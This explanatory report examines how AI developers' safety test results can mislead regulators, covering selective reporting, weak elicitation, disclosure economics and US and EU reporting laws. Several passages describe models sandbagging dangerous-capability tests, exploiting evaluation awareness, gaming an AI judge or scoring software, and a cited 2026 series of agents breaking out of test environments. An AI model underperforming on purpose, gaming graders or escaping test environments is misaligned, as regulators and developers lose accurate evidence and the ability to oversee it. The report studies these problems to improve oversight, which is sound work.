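# Developer misreporting and model deception as threats to AI safety testing

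## How do AI test results reach a regulator, and where can they go wrong?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate their most capable models before release. Some tests concern abilities that could contribute to mass casualties, such as helping a user work with a dangerous pathogen or attack a computer network. Several governments now have laws that depend on the results, but their officials mostly read the developers' reports instead of running the tests themselves.

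Such an account can mislead an official for two reasons. One is model deception, in which the model behaves in a way that gives its testers a false picture of its abilities, actions or aims. The other is developer misreporting, in which the company gives a regulator or the public a misleading account of its tests through falsehood, selection, framing or silence. The two can look the same to the official, since either can produce a reassuring number. But they arise at different points, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

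### One score, from test run to desk

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone with a dangerous biology task. Its staff write 100 questions about why a laboratory procedure with a harmful virus failed and how to fix it. The company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards if a model answers at least 65 correctly. A level of dangerous ability that triggers such a requirement, in a developer's policy or in law, is called a capability threshold. The model answers 58 correctly.

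Test results can go wrong before the model answers any questions. Whoever chose written questions assumed that a model's answers show how useful it would be to someone working in a laboratory, which may be false. The model has no influence over this choice, but the company does, and it could pick questions it expects the model to fail.

The company also has to choose which version of the model to test. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, during training. A score from a checkpoint saved three weeks before release describes that checkpoint, and later training may have made the released model better at biology. Scores also depend on safeguards. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and filters block some of what gets through. Pre-mitigation results come from tests before the developer applies these safeguards, and post-mitigation results come from tests afterwards.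 Suppose 58 is the pre-mitigation score, and the release version declines 40 of the questions and gets only 31 right. Both scores are accurate, but the 31 describes what an ordinary customer would get from the model, while the 58 is closer to what a thief with a copy of it could get. A reader who sees only the 31, without a label, will probably take it for a measure of the model's ability.

The next step is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a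 single attempt and 100% with several. The model is old now, but the general lesson still applies. Success on a test proves that a model can do at least that much, but failure doesn't prove inability, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything. The invented score of 58 came from a plain prompt; with a search tool and ten tries at each question, the same model might reach 74.

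The model can also corrupt the evidence at this stage. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, so that testers underestimate the model's ability. A reported score of 58 looks the same whether the model sandbagged or the testers failed to draw out its full ability. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes sandbagging easier. Barnett and Thiergart describe a possible case in which a model recognises a test of hacking skill and performs badly on purpose, and its developer then protects it with inadequate security.

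A person or, often, another language model then marks the answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, describes how a model used as a judge can misclassify refusals and skew the results in one direction unless people check a sample. The tested model may also influence its score if it can write wrong answers that satisfy the judge, or if the test setup lets it reach the scoring software. The guide recommends a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with different but similar questions. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74 to 89. A similar calculation gives a range of 48 to 67 for the invented score. That range includes 65, so on this evidence the company cannot rule out that its model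 belongs above the threshold.

Next the company's staff turn the number into a judgement, perhaps "below the threshold, ordinary safeguards suffice". From here on, any distortion nearly always comes from people, but it can also come from models, because developers use their own models inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists model evaluations among the sensitive tasks that developers give to these models. A model that grades or writes up tests has some influence over how the results are reported, as well as over the evidence itself.

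The judgement goes into a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release. Under the Canadian guide, a good report gives the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. The guide also accepts that evaluators should withhold some things, such as question sets that amount to weapons instructions, or methods for breaking safeguards. That is sensible, but it makes it hard for a reader outside the company to tell whether something was left out for safety or for convenience.

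Finally, an official reads the card. She has no copy of the model and no transcripts of its answers, and she may not know that a run with tools took place. Even an accurate and complete card can mislead her if she takes "scored below the threshold" to mean "the model cannot do the task".

### Misreporting, carelessness, deception and error

People can distort the account of a test in four ways. A company makes a false statement if its logs record a score of 74 but it reports 58 for the same run in its system card. It omits a result if it does two runs, scores 58 and 74, and publishes only the 58. It slants the framing if it publishes both scores but announces in the summary that performance was "below our threshold on the standard biology test" and mentions the 74 in an appendix as an experimental configuration. Careless testing can happen without any intent to mislead, as when staff try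 one prompt, run out of time and honestly believe the 58. It becomes misreporting when the company presents that quick run as a thorough one.

The distinction matters legally. California's frontier AI law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. On a plain reading, the clause covers the false 58 and may well cover the slanted summary. It is less clear whether it covers omissions, since it concerns statements. The careless staff could plead good faith, but their employer would still have to defend the claim as reasonable.

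Models can produce poor or misleading test results for ordinary reasons. A model that does not know why a laboratory procedure failed will give a wrong answer, perhaps a very confident one, but this is an error rather than deception. A refusal is not deception either, because the testers can see it. If test questions have leaked into the training data, the score will be too high without any attempt to mislead.

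A model is sandbagging when it has an ability but performs worse because it is being tested. Testers can look for this by asking the same question in a setting that does not resemble a test. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on correct answers, and this may restore a suppressed ability. Barnett and Thiergart think fine-tuning might work where people already know the answers. They expect it to fail for abilities beyond human knowledge, because nobody can supply the training examples.

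### Who must report what, and to whom

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If a model poses "systemic risk", *Article 55* of the Act also requires its developer to evaluate it, document attempts to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services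 within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their risk framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and must send that office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of risk from models in internal use. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It imposes much the same duties from January 1, 2027, but developers must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and have 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It sets similar publication and quarterly reporting duties and a 72-hour deadline for incidents, and developers report to the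 state's emergency management agency. Large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an annual independent auditor until January 1, 2028.

The transparency reports required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* appear to be due from 2027, because the clause on them has no start date of its own. But a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under a framework that the Act does not require until a year later.

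How the state laws apply to the invented 58 depends on whether the company releases the model. If it does, all three states require a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessment and its results, and a system card is enough. None of them routinely requires the company to send the regulator the full test record, so a state official without the power to test the model directly would ordinarily see only the same card as a journalist. All three laws also leave the developer to define the thresholds.

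The confidential channel carries other material. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for California's reporting portal, lists critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of risk from internal use. California exempts these from its public records law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a similar exemption. So if the company used its model only internally, the biology result could reach the official in confidence, but only within a summary, and the public might never see it.

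The EU's system leans more towards confidentiality. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists only one document that all providers must publish, a summary of the model's training content. The EU's Code of Practice, a companion to the Act, calls for fuller reports on each model, but Charnock and colleagues class these as non-public reports to regulators.

### Would a ban on deceiving evaluators come first?

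One proposal would make deceiving evaluators the first behaviour that regulation prohibits in AI systems, on the grounds that this would protect every other rule that depends on tests. For example, a rule that requires safeguards above a capability threshold takes effect only when a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, so a model that can appear weaker than it is can escape the rule.

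Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often assume that if a model shows no sign of an ability in evaluations, it probably cannot do harm with it. That assumption fails if the model is sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperforms in evaluations.

But the argument shows only that the test result will be accurate, while the rule is applied to the score the official reads. Suppose the prohibition works perfectly and the model scores 74 under good elicitation. If the company publishes the 58 from the earlier run instead, the extra safeguards are never put in place. Honest behaviour by the model is therefore necessary for rules of this kind, but not sufficient.

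A statute cannot bind a model, so the company would have to show that its model does not deceive evaluators. Its evidence would be another test result, which would reach the regulator by the same path as the biology score. The state laws already have a smaller version of this problem. They require developers to report when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A sandbagged biology test might qualify, since the test was designed to measure something else, but the developer that must report the sandbagging is also the party best placed to notice it.

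The prohibition still has a purpose, because misreporting can be detected. A company that misreports a result has logs of the test and employees who know what the logs contain, and a second tester with access to the model could repeat the test. But a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could do so for the second tester too, and an honest company might report the false result without knowing it was false.

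Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because regulators can hold the published record against them if a claim later proves false. But that record deters false claims only to the extent that someone can discover them. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outside party can check.

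## How can a developer mislead a regulator without stating a false number?

The threat of exposure deters false claims, but a developer can mislead a regulator without making any. It chooses which tests to run, which version of the model to test, how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and which results to publish. Each choice can lower the published score without making it inaccurate. Honest staff have to make the same choices, often in a hurry, so a low score alone doesn't show whether anyone meant to mislead.

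Outside safety testing, developers usually want high scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, that companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model to fit one closely to a general benchmark. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built the same habit into their simulation of developers, customers and regulators in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, where a developer always publishes the highest score it has obtained. Developers have the opposite incentive on tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score spares them the cost of stronger safeguards.

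### Reporting the most convenient run

Language models' outputs are partly random, so the same model can get different scores on the same questions. Suppose a model's true score on a 100-question test, its average over a very large number of runs, is 50. Scores on single runs are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around 50 with a standard deviation of 4. The developer's policy counts only scores under 47 as safe, so this model should fail.

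The limit of 47 is 0.75 standard deviations below the true score, so if scores are normally distributed, a single run passes by luck about 23% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that score fails only if all five runs score 47 or more. The probability of that is 0.773⁵, or about 28%. The lowest of five therefore passes about 72% of the time, and the lowest of ten about 92%. The average of five runs would fall under 47 only about 5% of the time.

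The published score would be real, but the official would not know how many runs the developer had chosen it from. If she knew it was the lowest of five, she could lower the limit to about 43.4, which would bring the chance of a lucky pass back to 23%.

How much a developer gains depends on how much the scores vary. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 4, the lowest of five scores would pass less than 1% of the time. But developers can add variation by rewording the prompt or changing the limit on answer length. Staff who try several settings in good faith end up with the same range of scores to choose from.

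A developer can also mislead a regulator through its choice of summary figure. In a sample report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their standard, an imaginary model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run, after testers made the prompt sound slightly more academic. Publishing only the average would accurately describe the model's typical behaviour but conceal the best run, which matters most if an attacker needs only one good answer.

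### Choosing the model, the effort and the tests

A developer can get a low score by making little effort to elicit a model's abilities. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking problems when testers allow one attempt at each. A real attacker can see whether an attack worked and try again. If all the problems are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the model would solve 83% with five attempts at each. The developer could publish the 30% and describe its elicitation as "extensive" without mentioning the limit of one attempt. McCaslin and colleagues cite a similar complaint about reports that mention "custom fine-tuning" but do not describe the data or the method.

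Testing a different checkpoint from the one released can also mislead a regulator, for example if the tested version scores 44 and another month of training raises the released version's score to 52. The developer can avoid this by describing the tested version in a sentence or two. SecureBio, an outside testing organisation, reported that it had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. Readers therefore know that the scores are for pre-release versions and that the filter did not lower them.

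A developer can also report only post-mitigation results, like the 31 in the earlier biology example, and leave out the 58 that the model scored without safeguards. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its refusals, may get performance close to the 58. Some developers also use "unlearning", training intended to remove dangerous knowledge, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to recover that knowledge. They also cite an OpenAI model card in which the safeguarded version did better than the unsafeguarded one on two chemical and biological tests. They explain that the training that removes refusals may also damage a model's abilities. A developer could therefore understate the danger by testing only the unsafeguarded version, so a careful reader would want both sets of results.

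A developer can also leave out whole tests. Suppose it runs four biology tests, and the model stays below the limit on three but exceeds it on the fourth, which requires a complete laboratory protocol. In the system card, the developer reports only the first three tests and correctly states that the model stayed below the limit on each. Dropping a test differs from dropping a run because the missing result may not be due to luck. The model might exceed the limit on the fourth test every time, and the card would not show it. A developer that expected this could avoid having a result to withhold by never running the fourth test.

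### Choosing what the score means

Sometimes the developer publishes all its results but adjusts the standard after seeing them. Suppose its staff have discussed thresholds of 45, 50 and 60 without settling on one, and the model then scores 57. They adopt 60, arguing that real laboratory work is harder than answering written questions. The argument may well be right, but they wouldn't have needed it if the model had scored 42. A reader who sees only "57, below our threshold of 60" can't tell when the threshold was chosen.

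A developer can also wait until it has seen a model's score, then choose the comparison with human experts that supports the conclusion it wants. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, experts average 62% on a whole test, while the microbiologists among them average 71.2% on the pathogen questions, which are their speciality. If a model scores 66% on both the whole test and the pathogen questions, it is above the expert average for the test but below the microbiologists' average for the pathogen questions.

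A developer can also avoid setting a threshold by stating a vague conclusion. For example, it might write that its model "does not provide significant uplift to novices", where uplift means improvement over what people could do without the model. If the developer never says how much uplift counts as significant, or how much training a novice has, no test result could contradict the sentence, whether the model scored 40 or 80. An official might still treat it as a finding because it appears in a technical document beside a table of numbers.

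### Why silence can give a bad result away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. Buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in a box, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with even three apples inside the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the number.

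Economists call this process unravelling, and it is easier to see with several developers. Suppose each of five developers has one safety score, on a scale where higher now means safer: 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If they all keep quiet, the regulator can only assume that each has the average score, 0.5. The developers with 0.9 and 0.7 do better by publishing. The remaining three average 0.3, so the developer with 0.5 publishes too. The last two average 0.2, so the developer with 0.3 also publishes. Only the developer with 0.1 is still silent, so the regulator can infer its score.

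Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for what he calls persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker. The interested party never has to leave a worse impression than the full truth would, because it can always tell the full truth. It cannot leave a better impression either, because a rational decision-maker's impressions cannot be too favourable on average.

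Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only part of the data, much like an official with a long system card. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. If a developer reports only the lowest of five runs, an official would be right to assume the same about the other four, provided the official knows that there were five.

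In Grossman's example of an apple market, a disclosure law would add nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose everything anyway. If AI testing worked the same way, a ban on false statements, such as California's, would be enough to make developers disclose all their results.

In AI testing, the regulator may not know which tests took place. Grossman's buyers, by contrast, know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can, in effect, verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggests studying a seller who holds an unknown number of data points, but he doesn't explore that case.

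### When silence works

A developer with a bad test result can pretend to have no result if the regulator cannot tell whether it ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar problem when he asked why managers hold back information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), in one case he studied, the sender may have no evidence, so a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

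Suppose the regulator believes that a developer ran a certain test with probability p = 0.5. Safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and higher scores are safer. Out of 100 developers, 50 have a score. If all 50 published, only untested developers would be silent, and the regulator would assume they had the average score, 0.5. Every developer with a score below 0.5 would then prefer silence. Once those 25 stay silent, the silent group consists of 50 untested developers averaging 0.5 and 25 tested ones averaging 0.25, so the regulator's estimate for the group drops to about 0.42. Developers with scores between 0.42 and 0.5 now do better by publishing, which lowers the estimate slightly further, until it settles at 0.41.

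The general solution uses the same reasoning. Let x be the cutoff below which developers keep quiet. A developer whose score is exactly x must do equally well either way, so the regulator's estimate after silence must also be x. With probability 1 − p the developer ran no test, and its expected score is 1/2. With probability p·x it ran the test and scored below x, and those scores average x/2. The weighted average of the two cases has to equal x:

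[(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x] = x

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

For any p above 0, the positive solution simplifies to x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Probability p that the developer ran the test | Cutoff x | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
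| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | none |

The cutoff reaches zero only when the regulator is certain that a test took place. If she is 99% sure, the worst 9% of scores still stay hidden, and those are the scores she most needs to see. If she is 90% sure, about two-thirds of silent developers are hiding a score. She can't distinguish them from the third that ran no test, so she gives every silent developer an estimated score of 0.24.

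The model assumes that any disclosed result is true, that disclosure costs nothing, and that the regulator interprets silence correctly. It also treats whether a developer tests as random. A real developer decides whether to test, and one that expects a bad score may choose not to. Untested AI systems would then be worse than average, and the regulator should be more suspicious of silence than these figures imply. But she may not be able to do much about it if the law lets her act only on a test result.

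*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), in its review of this literature, notes that disclosure costs can lead senders with poor results to withhold them even when everyone knows the results exist. For example, disclosing details of the questions in a biology test could help an attacker. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such a cost prevents full disclosure only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing.

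Even if all disclosed results are true, they can still mislead a regulator. A developer can truthfully report a score of 30% from a single attempt at each problem, or a score from an old checkpoint. The theory explains when developers will withhold results, but not whether the results they publish came from a good test.

### Registration and reporting standards

Because the cutoff depends on p, a regulator gains from knowing which tests took place even before she sees any scores. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds a similar effect in another model: the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the lower the cutoff below which the firm withholds it.

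Advance registration would give the regulator this knowledge. Before testing, a developer would file a plan with a public register or a trusted outside body. The plan would name the test, the checkpoint, the safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the rule for combining them and the threshold. Afterwards the developer would have to file the result or explain why there was none. Social scientists already register studies in advance, and medicine has used registers to counter selective publication of drug trials. Registration would have to be compulsory to solve Dye's problem, since a developer could otherwise leave out the tests it was worried about.

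McCaslin and colleagues illustrate one part of such a plan. In their example, a developer tells the British and American government AI testing institutes in advance which five findings would count towards a higher risk level, and that any three would be enough. The findings include scores above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks and a 30-point improvement in what novices can do. The developer may change its mind later, but it must say so openly. This prevents it from quietly moving the threshold and gives its conclusion a definite meaning.

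STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, applies after testing and has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. Each criterion earns full, half or no credit, and McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets all 28. Developers may withhold hazardous details if an independent party has seen them and confirms this in the report. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear account of a bad test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that every report it compared with STREAM was weak on elicitation details.

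A developer can meet STREAM's criteria without disclosing every run of a test. For full credit, it must say how many runs went into the published figure, but a developer that ran the test five times and kept one could correctly answer "one". Another criterion requires developers to publish results from tests under majorly different conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state explicitly that they did no such testing. This also matters under California's law, because a developer that hid those results would have to make a false statement to meet the criterion. But McCaslin and colleagues say that differences in how testers sample a model's answers usually don't count as major changes, so the developer could still leave out the four discarded runs.

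*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that gathers published results from many sources, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 scores. For each score, the tool shows who reported it, which details are missing, and whether other reports of the same measurement disagree. The live site requests settings from developers, such as the maximum output length, supporting software, test set and number of attempts.

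Comparing results from different sources could expose a score that a developer had picked or weakly elicited, since someone else's run would probably score higher. But Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in about half the cases. These gaps do not prove manipulation, because different settings can also produce them, and 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The tool also does not record commitments made before a test, which Reuel and colleagues leave to registration systems.

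The table shows what each remedy could reveal about each method, assuming that registration is compulsory and developers fill in their plans and reports truthfully.

| Method | Advance registration | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the most convenient run | Yes, if the plan fixes the number of runs and how to combine them | Partly: discarded repeats can stay out | Only if another party's score differs |
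| Weak elicitation | Shows the planned effort, but someone must judge it | Yes, for a reader able to judge the methods | Flags missing settings |
| Testing a different checkpoint | Yes, once the released version is known | Yes | Only if the original source names the version |
| Reporting only post-mitigation results | Yes, if the plan includes both kinds of test | Yes | Safeguards are not among the settings the site lists |
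| Choosing the threshold afterwards | Yes | Yes: the developer must say when it set the threshold | No |
| Leaving out a whole test | Yes | No: it grades only the tests in the report | Perhaps, if other developers report the same public test |
| Vague conclusions | Yes, if the plan says what would change the conclusion | Yes, through a similar requirement | No |

Private rehearsals would be harder to catch. In the worked example, rehearsing the same test five times before a registered run would not help a developer, because the new run would still have a 23% chance of a lucky pass. But the developer could try ten different biology tests in private, find the two on which its model does badly, and register only those. The plan would be accurate and the STREAM report complete, though the other eight tests would appear in neither. An outsider would need the developer's logs to discover them,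 or enough access to the model to run other tests.

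## How accurately have AI developers reported their tests?

Outsiders seldom see a developer's test logs, so they usually can't check a published score against the runs behind it. They can read the reports closely, repeat some of the tests, or wait for a regulator or journalist to obtain documents. The resulting evidence varies in strength. Anyone who reads a system card can confirm that a result is missing from it, but informed readers disagree about whether the published results justify the developer's conclusion. Allegations in a lawsuit still have to be proved, and no court in any of the cases below has found that a developer misreported its tests.

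Most of the evidence concerns what developers told the public. There is little evidence about their confidential reports to regulators, and the best of it comes from a dispute over subpoenas in California and from correspondence about Tesla's driving software.

### Results missing from public reports

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what six developers had published about their models, looking for test results from before and after the developer added safeguards. Only OpenAI had reported both in detail, in the system card for its o1 model.

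| Developer and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes | Little, by comparison |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, from a "low-refusal" version | No | How often that version still refused |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes | How often the model refused |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear | Which version Meta tested for help with weapons |
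| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | No | Briefly, on topics such as crime and fraud | Details of the tests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No | Everything: the model card had no safety evaluation |

These gaps are easy to verify, but they don't show that a developer hid a bad result. Google, for example, may never have tested Gemini 1.5 without its safeguards. How the model behaves without them would still be an important open question, because Google let cloud customers fine-tune it on any data they liked. Bowen and colleagues argue that this made the safeguards trivial to remove. In a separate experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models, they found that fine-tuning could greatly reduce refusals without lowering the models' scores on chemistry questions.

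Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused some requests. A reader who trusted the label would underestimate the models' abilities. Bowen and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency and do not accuse Meta of intending it.

Outside testers did not fill these gaps. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the British government's AI Safety Institute had mostly tested models with safeguards in place. Bowen and colleagues suggest the testers may have had little access to versions without them.

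### What a reader loses with half the results

Bowen and colleagues also tested four models themselves, but had no access to versions without safeguards. To estimate what the models knew, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a benchmark of chemistry knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The questions are mild enough that models almost never refuse them, so a safeguarded model's score still gives a minimum estimate of its knowledge.

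To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like a real attacker's. A filtering model then kept the 39 requests it classified as unsafe. Another language model judged whether each of the four models had complied.

| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
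| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 showed similar levels of knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with far more of the requests. Although o1 complied about as often as Claude and Gemini, it knew more chemistry, so a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker more. An official who saw only the knowledge results or only the compliance results would misjudge at least one model.

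The appropriate response also depends on the capability threshold. Bowen and colleagues first suppose that an accuracy above 60% is unacceptable. GPT-4o would then need stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe to offer through an online service its developer controls. Claude and Gemini might be safe even if anyone could download them. If the limit were 80%, all four models would pass, and GPT-4o's high compliance would mainly be a warning about its successors.

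With only 39 requests, a compliance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be chance, but the test is too small to rank the other three. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, which may have affected how readily it answered them. Bowen and colleagues say their numbers are an illustration, not a definitive assessment of any model.

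A developer could object that it needs only one set of results. If a model can't do anything dangerous even without safeguards, it hardly matters whether it refuses, and if it reliably refuses, its hidden abilities may not matter either. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the same safeguards are likely to hold on a more capable one, and that knowing a model's full abilities helps people prepare for when safeguards fail. Their reply is stronger against the second half of the objection, because a model that refuses today may comply after a jailbreak or fine-tuning, while a model that lacks a dangerous ability can't provide it even to someone who steals the model.

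### Missing and late reports

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, had outside experts grade seven companies on their safety practices for the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities such as help with biological or cyber attacks. Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had not. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

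The index covers much more than test reports, and its grades don't show whether any particular test score is accurate. A company that published detailed but flattering results might well get a better grade than one that published almost nothing.

Companies that usually report their tests have sometimes done so late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later. It had treated the first release as experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch this was because the model was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on their own classification of the release. A similar delay could now violate California's SB 53, but a developer can still dispute whether a release counts as a new frontier model.

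Developers have also been late to report incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a series of cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. OpenAI and other developers often disclosed these cases weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. OpenAI published a new disclosure framework on September 16 and promised to lean towards transparency even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

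A late report can still be accurate, and some of the delay may be time spent working out what happened, which can take weeks when an incident involves hundreds of agents. But while the developer investigates, the organisation whose computers the agents entered can't protect itself, and regulators rely on an outdated account of how well the developer controls its tests.

### Do the published results support the conclusions?

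A complete and timely report can still mislead if its results don't support its conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined public reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies published high scores and declared their models safe enough without explaining how they reached that conclusion from the scores.

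OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. It said that one was close to saturation, where strong models all score too high to be told apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats, which meant that they had not yet crossed its threshold. Stein-Perlman argued that the scores seemed to point towards dangerous ability and certainly didn't rule it out. OpenAI had not said what score would have changed its conclusion.

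Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities in this area. It published results from six multiple-choice tests and mentioned more open-ended testing, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern, while the larger Claude Opus 4 might not be. Stein-Perlman accepted that Sonnet was weaker than Opus but pointed out that it could still be dangerous.

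The cybersecurity reports had similar problems. OpenAI said its models didn't do well enough on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find hidden text. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI had not said what percentage would be too high. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, although the earlier model had already beaten two of the three. Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind because its cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right, even though it hadn't published its thresholds.

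Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies were underestimating their models through weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic warned readers that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why.

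Google DeepMind corrected one of its own scores by an even larger amount. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt allowed at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Perhaps his most troubling example is in a footnote. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that the model had done so well on a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench that the company no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. Anthropic didn't mention this in its report on the Claude 4 models, and said only that they were below the threshold. It may have had a good reason for going back to the test, but someone who read only the later report would not have known that the company had earlier judged the test inadequate.

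Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked out bad examples of elicitation because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. His essay therefore can't show how common the problem is. It also doesn't show that the companies' conclusions were wrong, since they may have had better evidence that they didn't publish. One reader defended the companies' high thresholds in a comment, arguing that a model could do very well on benchmarks and still be of limited use in real life, because benchmarks don't require it to remember and learn over a long project. That is a serious argument, but a developer that relies on it should say so in its report and explain what evidence would show that a model had become dangerous.

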